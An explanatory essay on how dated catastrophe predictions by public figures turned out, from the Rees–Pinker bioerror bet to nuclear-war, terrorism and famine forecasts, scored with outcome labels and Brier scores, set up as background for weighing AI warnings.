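# Dated catastrophe predictions by public figures: how they turned out and what they imply for AI warnings

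## What is a dated catastrophe prediction, and how is one scored?

Public figures have often predicted that a war, famine, financial crash or technological disaster would arrive by a particular year. Many of those years have passed, so anyone can now compare the predictions with what happened. More recently, prominent scientists and company heads have given similar dated warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), with the disaster some years away. Most people who hear such a warning cannot check the technical argument behind it, so they have to decide how much to believe it largely based on who is speaking. How earlier warnings by famous people turned out is some of the little evidence they have.

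A dated catastrophe prediction is a public statement that a specific, severe event will, or probably will, happen by a stated time. A fixed definition helps because a loose count of these predictions can give almost any answer. For example, a critic can treat a statement that something "could" happen as a prediction that it will, and an admirer can credit a forecaster with a crash that came fifteen years after the stated date.

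### The parts of a prediction

A complete prediction has six parts: the speaker, the date of the statement, the event, its scale, a deadline, and the speaker's confidence. If a part is missing, later arguments about the prediction tend to start there.

In the 1990s Kirkpatrick Sale, a writer who called himself a neo-Luddite, warned that civilisation would soon collapse. Kevin Kelly of the technology magazine Wired challenged him to a $1,000 bet. According to Kelly's account in Wired's *Wanna Bet?*, the terms were three disasters converging by 2020: a global currency collapse, significant warfare between rich and poor, and environmental problems that made whole continents unlivable. A currency collapse is easier to verify than the collapse of civilisation, but the terms set no threshold for "significant" warfare, so a judge would have to choose one.

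Long Bets, a website the Long Now Foundation (2020) set up in 2002 to make forecasters more accountable, requires most of these choices early. A predictor must give a name, an argument, a sum of money and an end date at least two years off. A challenger can then turn the prediction into a bet. After the end date, the foundation decides whether the predicted event happened, a ruling called the resolution, and pays the winner's chosen charity.

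Some predictions are easier to score than others. The science writer John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for superstring theory or any other unified theory of physics by 2020, and nobody did. But when the foundation reviewed old predictions about 2020, it answered "yes and no" to one that tickets into space would be available over the counter, because Virgin Galactic had sold seats but not over a counter. With most of the year still to run, it answered "yes" to a prediction that 75% of new US electricity generation would come from renewable sources, because the government had forecast in January that the year's figure would be 76%.

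A warning belongs in the tally if it passes three tests:

- The speaker was widely known at the time, and did not become famous afterwards for having been right.
- The statement is on record with its date, in the speaker's own writing, in a recording or in a report from the period.
- The event and the deadline are specific enough that a friend and an enemy of the speaker would look for the same thing.

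Religious prophecies are excluded even when they carry a date, because they rest on claimed revelation rather than evidence about armies, harvests or machines. The warnings that qualify are not a random sample, because somebody had to notice them and write them down. Whether to trust a base rate (how often predictions of a given kind come true) drawn from such a sample is a separate question.

### Deadlines for harm, deadlines for action, and probabilities

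"Famine will strike by 1985" means that people will starve before the end of 1985, while "we have until 1985 to prevent famine" means that after 1985 it will be too late to prevent a famine that may begin decades later. The two statements sound alike, and a headline writer can easily turn one into the other, but a good harvest in 1985 refutes the first and has almost no bearing on the second.

A deadline for action is hard to check even in hindsight. A scorer would have to know whether the harm became unavoidable at the stated date, which nobody can observe directly, and whether governments did what the speaker asked. If they did and no famine followed, the statement may have been a self-defeating prediction, a warning that fails because people act on it, or it may have been wrong from the start. The absence of a famine doesn't show which. A deadline for action therefore gets an outcome label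 only if the speaker also dated the harm, and then the harm's date is the one that counts.

"There is a 20% chance of famine by 1985" is a third kind of claim. Someone who says this thinks famine is unlikely but still worth worrying about. If no famine comes, the statement shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction, because the speaker gave that outcome an 80% chance. A stated probability therefore needs a score rather than the verdict of right or wrong that can be given to a flat "will happen".

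### The outcome labels

Suppose an economist says in 2010 that US share prices will fall by half before the end of 2015. Six labels describe the possible outcomes.

| Label | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Came true | The event happened at the stated scale by the deadline | Prices halve in 2014 |
| Partly true | The event came, but not at the stated scale | Prices fall by a quarter in 2014 |
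| Late | The event happened at the stated scale after the deadline | Prices halve in 2018 |
| Failed | The deadline passed and nothing close to the event has happened | Prices rise |
| Disputed | Informed people disagree about whether the event happened | Two standard price indices give different answers |
| Still open | The deadline has not passed | It is 2013 |

A prediction scored as "late" should be listed with the length of the delay. Crashes and wars recur, so without a time limit, nearly every prediction of one would eventually count as late rather than failed. An investor who followed the economist's advice by selling everything in 2010 and waiting until 2018 would not have thought it was nearly right.

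### The Brier score and calibration

The standard measure for a prediction that states a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast that was certain and wrong.

| Stated probability | Score if the event does not come | Score if it does |
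|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

If the disaster never happens, someone who gave it a 95% chance scores more than twenty times worse than someone who gave it 20%. A tally of "failed doomsday predictions" that counts both equally doesn't show this difference.

Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating their honest belief. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 20%, saying 20% gives an expected score of 0.16. Exaggerating to 95% to get attention gives 0.7225, and playing it down to 5% to seem sensible gives 0.1825. Speakers who care more about being heard than about their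 score may still exaggerate.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives a 20% chance to each of fifty different events, about ten of them occur. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so it can't be done for a public figure who has predicted only one catastrophe.

The same shortage of data limits what anyone can learn when a single deadline passes without a disaster. Suppose one person puts the chance of a disaster by a certain date at 20% and another puts it at 1%. The probability that nothing happens by that date is 0.80 if the first person is right and 0.99 if the second is. The ratio of these numbers, 0.81, is called a likelihood ratio. It measures how probable the evidence is if one claim is true, relative to how probable it is if the other is. A ratio of 1 would mean the evidence was useless,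 so a ratio of 0.81 means it is weak. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should, after the date passes without a disaster, give the 20% view about a 45% chance of being right.

When no disaster occurs, the evidence counts much more heavily against a confident prediction. If the first person had said 95%, they would have given the quiet outcome a probability of only 0.05, and the ratio against the 1% view would be about 0.05, a twentyfold shift. If someone gives 20% to each of ten unrelated disasters and none occurs, the ratio against the 1% view falls to about 0.12. Each disaster that does occur multiplies the ratio by 20 in favor of the 20% view. The same arithmetic applies to the separate question of how far a warning should move a listener before the outcome is known.

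### A hard case: the Rees–Pinker bet

Martin Rees, a former Astronomer Royal and president of the Royal Society, made a prediction that has nearly all six parts, yet people still disagree about whether it came true. In 2002 he bet $1,000 that by 2020 an instance of "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people. Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes this first version from Rees's book *Our Final Hour*.

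The version on the Long Bets site counts casualties, whereas the book counted deaths. One act of bioterror, or one bioerror, must cause a million casualties within a six-month period that begins by the end of 2020. Rees defined bioerror as something that has the same effect as a terror attack but arises from inadvertence rather than evil intent. According to Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, the casualty count was to be the highest figure from a short list of health bodies, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control. It would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and it would exclude indirect deaths. A germ that put a million people in hospital and killed a tenth of them would therefore meet this wording but not the book's.

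Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had written two books on the long decline of violence, poverty and disease, took the other side in 2017 for a stake of $400. The bet lacks only a stated confidence. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that Long Bets requires equal stakes from both sides. The wager therefore suggests at most that Rees thought the event more likely than not and Pinker thought it less likely than not. Even that may be inferring too much, because the winnings go to charity and Rees fervently hoped to lose.

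Rees argued that biotechnology was advancing so fast that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophe. Besides organised terrorists, he feared lone individuals with the mindset of people who write computer viruses, and he expected regulation to be about as ineffective as drug laws. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), a joint account by the two men, lists developments that increased this worry. In 2011 two research groups showed how to make the H5N1 flu virus both more virulent and more transmissible, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which implied that someone could also build smallpox. Rees added that years of gradual gains can hide a growing risk of one very large loss.

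Pinker replied partly that people overrate any disaster they can picture, and that they treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. He also argued from base rates that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely. The successful bioterror attacks he could find were the Rajneeshee cult's, which sickened 751 people and killed none, and the anthrax letters, which killed five. An accidental leak from a Soviet anthrax weapons plant had killed 66. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, or bombings would happen daily, and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He did accept that pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that very large ones are unlikely but not astronomically so.

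Covid-19 met the prediction's scale and deadline. The science writer Matt Ridley puts the confirmed death toll for the second half of 2020 alone at about 1.4 million. Only the cause was in doubt, which mattered because Rees had worded the prediction to exclude natural pandemics. Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. Both men quickly agreed that Pinker was right if the virus, SARS-CoV-2, jumped from animals to people, and that Rees was right if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors recorded the first cases.

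Onlookers were more confident about the bet's outcome than the bettors were. During 2020 the Long Now Foundation wrote that the event had not yet happened. A column in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021), called it "already clear" that Rees had won, and cited 1.8 million deaths in 2020. But the bet also depended on the pandemic's origin, which a death toll can't establish. Rees and Pinker discussed the result by email in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then favoured an animal origin, which would have given Pinker the win, but both men thought a laboratory leak too plausible to dismiss, so they put off the decision. By June they were writing that the bet might never be settled.

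In 2022 Rees and Pinker stopped waiting for the fact to be established and chose a proxy. According to Ridley, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had said that a lab leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, that the idea came from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The site asked users whether at least two public health agencies would make that claim before January 1, 2025. Late in the period, the median forecast was a 2% chance.

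That figure was a forecast about agencies, and Ridley, who thinks Rees was right, objected to the proxy for that reason. Most of the agencies on the list had never taken a position on the origin and had no reason to, and their silence counted in Pinker's favour. The Chinese agency was not going to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. The objection looks sound as far as the science goes, and the bettors' own opinions support it. In December 2024 Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker expected to win the bet, but he put the chance of a lab leak at 0.6, which means he thought Rees was probably right about what had happened.

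Pinker still defends the procedure in his letter. He argues that a scientist should keep revising a belief as evidence comes in, whereas a bet needs a fixed criterion and a date, and that the original terms were "too-vague-to-settle". He refers to "my winning the bet" but says this does not resolve the scientific question. In late January 2025 the CIA released an assessment that a laboratory origin was more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had low confidence in the conclusion and had not based it on new intelligence. The assessment would not have counted toward the bet, because it came weeks after the deadline and the CIA is not a public health agency.

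Later evidence has not settled the question. An expert group convened by the WHO reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal source, but WHO (2025) announced that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" because much of the information needed was still missing. In 2026, 23 of the group's 27 original members repeated both points in *Nature*, in an article that the University of Nebraska Medical Center excerpted as *COVID's origins*. Virologists who study the question are less divided than the US intelligence agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). Many of them find the case for an animal origin overwhelming, chiefly because the earliest known cases cluster around a Wuhan market where traders sold live wild animals. By contrast, Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, finds odds strongly in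 favour of a research-related origin, based on the type of virus, the city, the missing animal host and features of the viral sequence.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) polled more than 50 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, who together gave a natural origin a 74% probability. The blogger Scott Alexander later used such polls to settle a separate, much larger bet on whether two more years of evidence would swing superforecasters to the lab-leak side. They did not switch, and Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* in August 2026 that he had won $250,000. He admitted that his bet relied at least as much on the observation that decisive evidence rarely turns up four to six years after an event as on the virus's origin.

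Pinker won the wager under its amended terms, but the prediction still counts as "disputed" because that label depends on what happened in Wuhan rather than on who pays the charity. Had Rees given the claim 80% confidence, its Brier score would be 0.04 if the virus came out of a laboratory and 0.64 if it came from an animal.

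## How did predictions of war and nuclear attack turn out?

When predictions of war are hard to score, the problem is usually their wording. The events themselves are less disputed than Rees's pandemic, and everyone agrees that the Second World War began in September 1939. But several of the most quoted warnings had no date, and others had a condition that later writers dropped.

### Between the wars

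In *The economic consequences of the peace*, published in December 1919, the British economist John Maynard Keynes attacked the Treaty of Versailles, which imposed reparations on Germany after the First World War. He wrote that if the victors set out to impoverish Central Europe, "vengeance, I dare predict, will not limp." A "final civil war" between reaction and revolution would follow, worse than the war just ended, and it would destroy the civilisation of the time whoever won. He gave no date, saying only that nothing could delay it "for very long".

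Many readers have treated the passage as a prophecy of the Second World War, which began twenty years later, but Keynes described a civil war between political forces, and the war of 1939 was mainly between states. A textbook that reprints part of his book adds that his warning of economic disaster seemed to come true in the German collapse of 1923 and the crash of 1929. However, the treaty may not have done the damage on which his prediction of war depended. The French economist Étienne Mantoux argued in *The Carthaginian Peace* that Germany had ample resources to pay reparations and lacked only the wish for peace.

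The book may have helped bring on the war. World sales passed 100,000 by August 1920, according to the Marshall Library's *Economic Consequences of the Peace*, and the belief that the treaty was unfair spread widely in Britain and the United States. Voters who think a treaty is unfair are less willing to enforce it. Nobody can measure how much this mattered in the 1930s, but a warning can raise the chance of a disaster as well as lower it. Since "for very long" isn't a deadline, the prediction gets no outcome label.

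The novelist H. G. Wells gave a date for war in *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), a history of the future with a chapter called "The Last War Cyclone, 1940-50". In the book, the war starts in January 1940 with a clash between Germany and Poland over the port of Danzig. The real war started four months earlier over the same dispute.

In 1933 Wells predicted that the war would start only a few months later than it did, but he badly misjudged which country to fear. The literary blog Raritania (2013) points out that he expected a weak Germany. In the novel, Poland makes the first major attack, an air raid on Berlin, and then holds its own. He also thought the Depression was the final collapse of capitalism, so he expected the New Deal to fail and the United States to be too weak to intervene much in Europe. The novel's war also ends in plague and the breakdown of governments, which didn't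 happen, so "partly true" is the fairest label.

Stanley Baldwin's warning had more political weight, because he had twice been prime minister and led the largest party in the government when he spoke in a House of Commons debate on disarmament on 10 November 1932. Airminded (2007), a blog on the history of air power, reproduces his reasoning for the speech's famous line, "the bomber will always get through". Baldwin argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so defenders of one large town would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, often in cloud. He said no expert in Europe would claim this was possible, and concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

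Baldwin ended the speech by telling the young whom to blame when the next war comes and "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will ...", according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. He gave no year, though he did not expect a great war "just yet" and thought few of his colleagues would live to see one. The Second World War began less than seven years later, and Baldwin lived until 1947. The speech made a deep impression. One member said it should be posted up in every school, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

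Both sides of the House feared the bomber. Clement Attlee, Labour's deputy leader, said in the same debate that civilisation would be wiped out unless air warfare was restrained. Baldwin repeated the claim in October 1933, saying that in his view another European war would be the end of civilisation, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. A month later, the headline of *Fatal to Victors*, on Papers Past, used the weaker wording "would probably mean".

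The prediction can be scored without a calendar date because it was tied to the next war, which came. That war was terrible, and bombers did wreck cities. But Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay on failed predictions of technological doom, puts the death toll at around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as in the seventeenth-century Thirty Years' War. It also estimates that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused probably less than a tenth of the deaths, whereas Baldwin had expected air power to do more than any other force. The war ended with two atomic bombs, though, and a war fought with many of them might have come much closer to what he described.

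Part of his argument was out of date within a few years because radar, which British scientists first demonstrated in 1935, meant that fighters no longer had to search all that sky. By the mid-1930s, Airminded notes, Baldwin was now citing the line as a reason for Britain to match other countries' air forces, while Labour cited it to show that air armaments were futile.

In 1937 British planners estimated that a German air offensive would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure twice as many. Richard Titmuss, who wrote the official history of wartime social policy, traced such figures to a rule of thumb of fifty casualties per ton of bombs, which the Air Staff had worked out from a few First World War raids. German bombs and missiles actually killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in nearly six years.

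The planners correctly predicted that Germany would bomb British cities, but they overestimated the deaths by a factor of ten. They had assumed an all-out attack from the first day. Heavy bombing of London instead began a year into the war, and each ton of bombs killed far fewer people than the rule implied. Shelters and evacuation saved some lives but can't explain most of the gap, since many evacuees had gone home before the raids started. Ministers who feared the predicted knock-out blow had an extra reason to avoid a confrontation with Hitler in 1938.

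### Nuclear war

After 1945 people again predicted the end of civilisation, which nuclear weapons could now plausibly bring about. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the century ended: human life would end, the survivors of a catastrophe would revert to barbarism, or a single government would control all the major weapons. None of the three happened. The political scientist John Mueller quotes the passage in his essay *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), where he argues that nuclear fears have been exaggerated.

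C. P. Snow, a novelist who had been a scientist and a government official, gave a much shorter deadline in an address to American scientists in December 1960. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *State Department in Statement to FAS Eases Restrictions on Government Scientists* printed the text. Snow said China and several other states would have a stock of nuclear bombs within six years at most. He added, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of these bombs are going off." He called this a certainty and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

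Mueller quotes Snow's "certainty" of disaster but leaves out the condition attached to it. Snow said governments could either accept some risk by restricting nuclear arms, starting with an agreement to stop tests, or face certain disaster as the arms race sped up and other countries joined it. He wanted to persuade scientists that a sane person chooses a risk over a certainty.

No nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in an attack during the ten years Snow specified. The nearest thing was a crash in 1966, when an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs went off, scattering plutonium. For the most part, the world took the path that Snow had said led to certain disaster. The 1963 treaty banning all but underground tests would be a weak defence of his prediction, since testing continued underground and the combined American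 and Soviet stockpiles roughly doubled during the decade.

Snow based his certainty on the argument that if enough countries have enough weapons, some will go off through accident, folly or madness. He called this a statistical truth. It may be true given unlimited time, but it doesn't establish how long the wait will be. For an explosion to be 95% likely within ten years, the chance in each year would have to be about 26%, and Snow offered no evidence for anything so high. He also expected the bomb to spread faster than it did, as did John F. Kennedy, who said during the 1960 campaign that there might be ten, fifteen or twenty nuclear countries by the 1964 election, when there were in fact five.

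Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist known for calculating how a country might survive a nuclear war, was more careful with numbers. According to the Hudson Institute, which he co-founded, he feared in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that without clearer thinking there would be a "cataclysm" by 2000 and perhaps as early as 1965. He later revised his view, telling an audience of journalists in 1965 that the outlook was safer and calmer than five years before, according to WNYC's *Herman Kahn on World Annihilation, 1965* (2012). He said the biggest change was in estimates of how many countries would get the bomb. China had tested one, but India and others that could build one were hesitating or had decided not to.

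A man introducing one of Kahn's later lectures, preserved in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, summed up the argument by saying that even a one-in-fifty risk would mean a 50% chance of nuclear war by 2000. That is correct if the risk is yearly, because the chance of getting through thirty-five years without a war is then 0.98 to the 35th power, or about 0.49.

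The chance of no nuclear war over the forty years from 1960 to 2000 is about 0.45 on Kahn's figure and 0.92 if the yearly risk was one in five hundred. The likelihood ratio is about 0.48, so a person who began with even odds between the two figures should have ended the century giving Kahn's about a one in three chance of being right. Forty years without nuclear war are therefore not very strong evidence against Kahn's figure, though ten years were enough to show that Snow's prediction was wrong.

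Mueller's main argument is that none of the feared nuclear disasters has occurred, so "either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." This is a good argument against anyone who thought disaster was certain, but not against someone who put the risk at 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1960 to 2018 unharmed would be about 31%, which takes no extraordinary luck. Nina Tannenwald, who answered him in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, put more weight on near misses. These are useful evidence because people can only look back on predictions of extinction that failed. But it is hard to estimate a probability from a near miss, because analysts would have to know how many more things had to go wrong before missiles were launched.

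Helen Caldicott, an Australian doctor, became one of the best-known campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1980s. She is often said to have claimed that Ronald Reagan's re-election would make nuclear war a mathematical certainty. Ertelt (1984), in *Caldicott scorns apathy; supports Mondale*, reported a looser prediction from a talk she gave at the University of Oregon less than three weeks before the election. She backed Reagan's opponent and told the crowd that if they did nothing after she spoke, "the world will probably die." She said she was there "to mobilize you."

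That sentence has a condition and a "probably" but no date. Reagan won, and Caldicott kept issuing warnings. In April 1986, in *Stop the Nuclear Madness*, she told an audience that the American confrontation with Libya "could induce a nuclear war". The next year Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. Caldicott was plainly wrong about where his presidency was heading, but neither report contains a dated prediction that can be scored.

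### Nuclear terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, fears of nuclear attack shifted from superpowers to terrorist groups. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, wrote in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism* that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States in the coming decade was more likely than not if governments stayed on their current path. A year later, Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in security and weapons proliferation. On average, they gave about a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry it out.

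In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent reported on weapons of mass destruction. It said terrorists were more likely than not to use one somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and urgently. It thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

None of these attacks took place. The worst chemical attack in the commission's five-year period was the August 2013 sarin attack near Damascus, which the United States and its allies attributed to Syrian government forces. Letters laced with ricin reached American officials' mail systems in spring 2013 but killed nobody.

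By strict scoring, Allison's and the commission's forecasts were mild failures. "More likely than not" could mean as little as 51%, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, barely worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. The Lugar average scores better, at 0.08. But Allison and the commission put an unprecedented event above even odds, and policymakers took that as an alarm.

Allison later defended the book in an article arguing that the world had largely changed the odds rather than beaten them. Governments had secured or removed bomb material in many countries, and world leaders had held a series of summits on the problem. He could be right, and his original wording allowed for this. The same defence is less convincing for the commission. In January 2010 it issued a report card on the government's response and gave an F for preparations against a biological attack, the kind it considered most likely.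 The attack had not happened even though, by the commission's own assessment, the decisive action had not been taken.

Mueller argues instead that the risk was low all along. To build a bomb, a terrorist group would have to trust foreign collaborators, obtain and move closely guarded material, set up a professional machine shop, and get a bulky, untested weapon to its target while hiding from a worldwide search. Every step has to succeed. If there were five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the plan would succeed about 3% of the time. He adds that states are unlikely to give terrorists a weapon because they would risk being blamed and punished. He thinks the forecasters saw that terrorists wanted to do harm and inferred that they could.

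The steps aren't independent, because a group skilled enough for one is probably better at the rest. Several groups could also try. But the argument explains why terrorist groups made so little progress even before most of the new security measures were in place, which Allison's doesn't. Both causes probably played a part, and the record doesn't show whether governments reduced the danger or it was always small.

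### Recent warnings

In May 2016 General Sir Richard Shirreff, who had been NATO's second most senior commander in Europe until 2014, published a novel called *2017: War with Russia*. In it, Russia seizes a land corridor through Ukraine to Crimea and then attacks the Baltic states, which are NATO members. Shirreff presented the story as a plausible future that NATO could still prevent by strengthening its defences, so he was claiming less than the title suggests. No such war happened in 2017. Russia did seize a land corridor to Crimea in 2022, five years later than in the novel, but no war between Russia and the West followed.

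General Mike Minihan, the head of the US Air Force's transport and refuelling command, made a flatter prediction, this time of war with China, in a memo to his officers that leaked in January 2023. He wrote that he hoped he was wrong, but "my gut tells me we will fight in 2025." He reasoned that Xi Jinping had secured a third term, Taiwan's 2024 presidential election would give Xi a pretext, and the American election that year would distract Washington. The Pentagon said the memo did not represent its view. The two countries did not go to war in 2025. Like Caldicott, Minihan wanted his audience to act, and most of the memo consisted of orders to prepare.

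In October 2022, as Russian officials hinted at using nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at one in six. He reached the figure by multiplying his guesses for successive steps of escalation. He gave no deadline, but an imminent war would surely have started by now. His Brier score is only 0.03 because he gave a five-in-six chance that there would be no such war. That outcome was 0.84 times as likely under his forecast as under a forecast of 1%, which is weak evidence that he was too worried.

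The US government correctly predicted the timing of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to within days. On 3 December 2021 *The Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had found Russia was planning an offensive as early as the start of 2022, with up to 175,000 troops. On 11 February the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said an invasion could begin before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack within days and that Kyiv would be a target. Russian forces crossed the border on 24 February and advanced on Kyiv.

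American officials were less accurate about what came next. Many expected Kyiv to fall within days, but Ukraine held it, and by early April the Russians had withdrawn from around the city.

### Why the invasion warnings were right

Biden's final warning covered about a week, Snow's ten years, and Kahn's forty. Over forty years, many people can change their minds, including leaders who aren't yet in office. By mid-February 2022, the decision to invade Ukraine rested mainly with one man, Vladimir Putin, who had already moved his army into position.

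The preparations were also visible to people outside government. Commercial satellites photographed the camps and vehicles, and reporters learned that the army was moving blood supplies towards the border. But this evidence can't have been enough by itself to show that Russia would invade, because French and German officials could see the same troops and many still doubted it. France's top general later said that his country's intelligence services had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would be too high for Putin to try. That was a judgment about whether an invasion made sense, whereas the Americans and the British had intelligence about what the Russian leadership was planning.

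Secret intelligence has misled governments too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush warned that America must not let one of the world's most dangerous regimes threaten it with the most destructive weapons. Mueller notes that Saddam Hussein had shelved his secret weapons programmes years earlier. Outsiders had no good way to check Bush's warning, because the weapons were supposed to be hidden. By contrast, in 2022 anyone could check satellite pictures to see whether the Russian army was still near Ukraine.

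The invasion warnings gave a deadline of days or weeks and relied on information about the decision itself and on preparations that sceptics could inspect. Minihan's memo gave a deadline two years away and relied on a gut feeling, although his rank gave him access to plenty of secret material. Allison based his forecast on terrorist groups' desire for a bomb and on poorly guarded stocks of uranium and plutonium, but no known plot was close to producing one. One success is too few to prove a rule, but the difference in evidence was apparent before anyone knew the outcomes.

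The table leaves out Keynes and Caldicott, who gave no deadline. It includes Baldwin and the air-raid planners because the war that would test their predictions did happen.

| Warning | Event and deadline | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin, 1932 | The next war wipes out European civilisation | Flat "will" | Partly true |
| Wells, 1933 | European war over Danzig from 1940, then general collapse | None; a novel | Partly true |
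| British planners, 1937 | Bombing kills 600,000 in sixty days | Planning estimate | Partly true; about 60,000 died in the whole war |
| Russell, 1951 | Extinction, barbarism or world government by 2000 | Near certain | Failed |
| Kahn, 1960 | Nuclear cataclysm by 2000, without clearer thinking | A fear; later put at about 50% | Failed; Brier score 0.25 at 50% |
| Snow, 1960 | Nuclear bombs go off by the end of 1970, unless states restrict them | "Certainty" | Failed |
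| Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorism in the United States by 2014, on the current path | More likely than not | Failed |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere by 2015 | About 29% | Did not happen; Brier score 0.08 |
| Graham-Talent commission, 2008 | Terrorists use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, unless the world acts | More likely than not | Failed |
| Shirreff, 2016 | War between Russia and NATO in 2017 | Plausible; a novel | Failed |
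| US government, early 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine within weeks, then within days | Rose from "could" to "convinced" | Came true |
| Tegmark, October 2022 | Imminent global nuclear war | One in six | Did not happen; Brier score 0.03 |
| Minihan, 2023 | War between the United States and China in 2025 | "My gut tells me" | Failed |

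## How did predictions of famine and environmental collapse turn out?

The people who predicted mass famine in the 1960s used published figures that anyone could check, whereas the American officials who predicted the invasion of Ukraine relied largely on secret intelligence. In the 1960s, the world's population was doubling about every 37 years, and food production in poor countries seemed to be falling behind. The best-known famine forecaster was Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies. He won some of the highest honours in his field and appeared on the *Tonight Show* dozens of times, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). He died on 13 March 2026, aged 93.

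### The famines of the 1970s

Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

Ehrlich reasoned from compound growth. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, so a poor country has to double its food, roads and doctors in that time to maintain the same standard of living. Medicine and insecticides had cut death rates since the war while birth rates stayed high, and Ehrlich thought that either birth rates would fall or death rates would rise. In 1966 harvests were so bad that each person had on average 2% less to eat, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich attributed the next year's much better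 harvest largely to good weather, but he didn't think the earlier shortages were just bad luck.

Critics sometimes attribute predictions to Paul Ehrlich that he didn't make. The Population Bomb contains three stories about wars and food riots in the near future, which he called "just possibilities, not predictions." The claim that India could not feed 200 million more people by 1980 came from another expert, Raymond Ewell, whom Ehrlich quoted with approval. Gold-Plated Witch on Wheels (2009), a blog, credits the claim to Ehrlich. India's population had grown by a little under 200 million by 1980, and the country was able to feed the additional people.

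The same blog quotes the book's opening with a different date, "In the 1970s and 1980s". This wording comes from later editions, which extended the prediction by ten years.

The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) lists the famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. The totals below are sums of the deaths in that list, with each famine's deaths spread evenly over the years it lasted.

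| Decade | Famine deaths | Deadliest famine in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | About 22 million | China, Great Leap Forward |
| 1970s | 3.8 million | Bangladesh |
| 1980s | 1.6 million | Ethiopia |
| 1990s | 0.9 million | North Korea |
| 2000s | 0.5 million | Eastern Congo |
| 2010s | 1.1 million | Nigeria |

"Hundreds of millions" of deaths means at least 200 million, more than fifty times the number of people who died in famines in the 1970s. Famine deaths for the 1970s and 1980s together came to 5.4 million. The world death rate fell.

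These numbers are rough. World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) notes a remarkable lack of studies of famine deaths between the 1960s and the 1990s, especially in Africa. But researchers would have had to miss about 98% of the deaths for Ehrlich to be right. The list also leaves out people who die of ordinary hunger between famines, which is a stronger objection. Ehrlich did count them, and estimated that at least 3.5 million people starved to death in 1968. But 200 million deaths in a decade would still mean 20 million a year, nearly six times that minimum. The historian Paul Sabin notes in *The Bet* (2013) that life expectancy instead rose almost everywhere.

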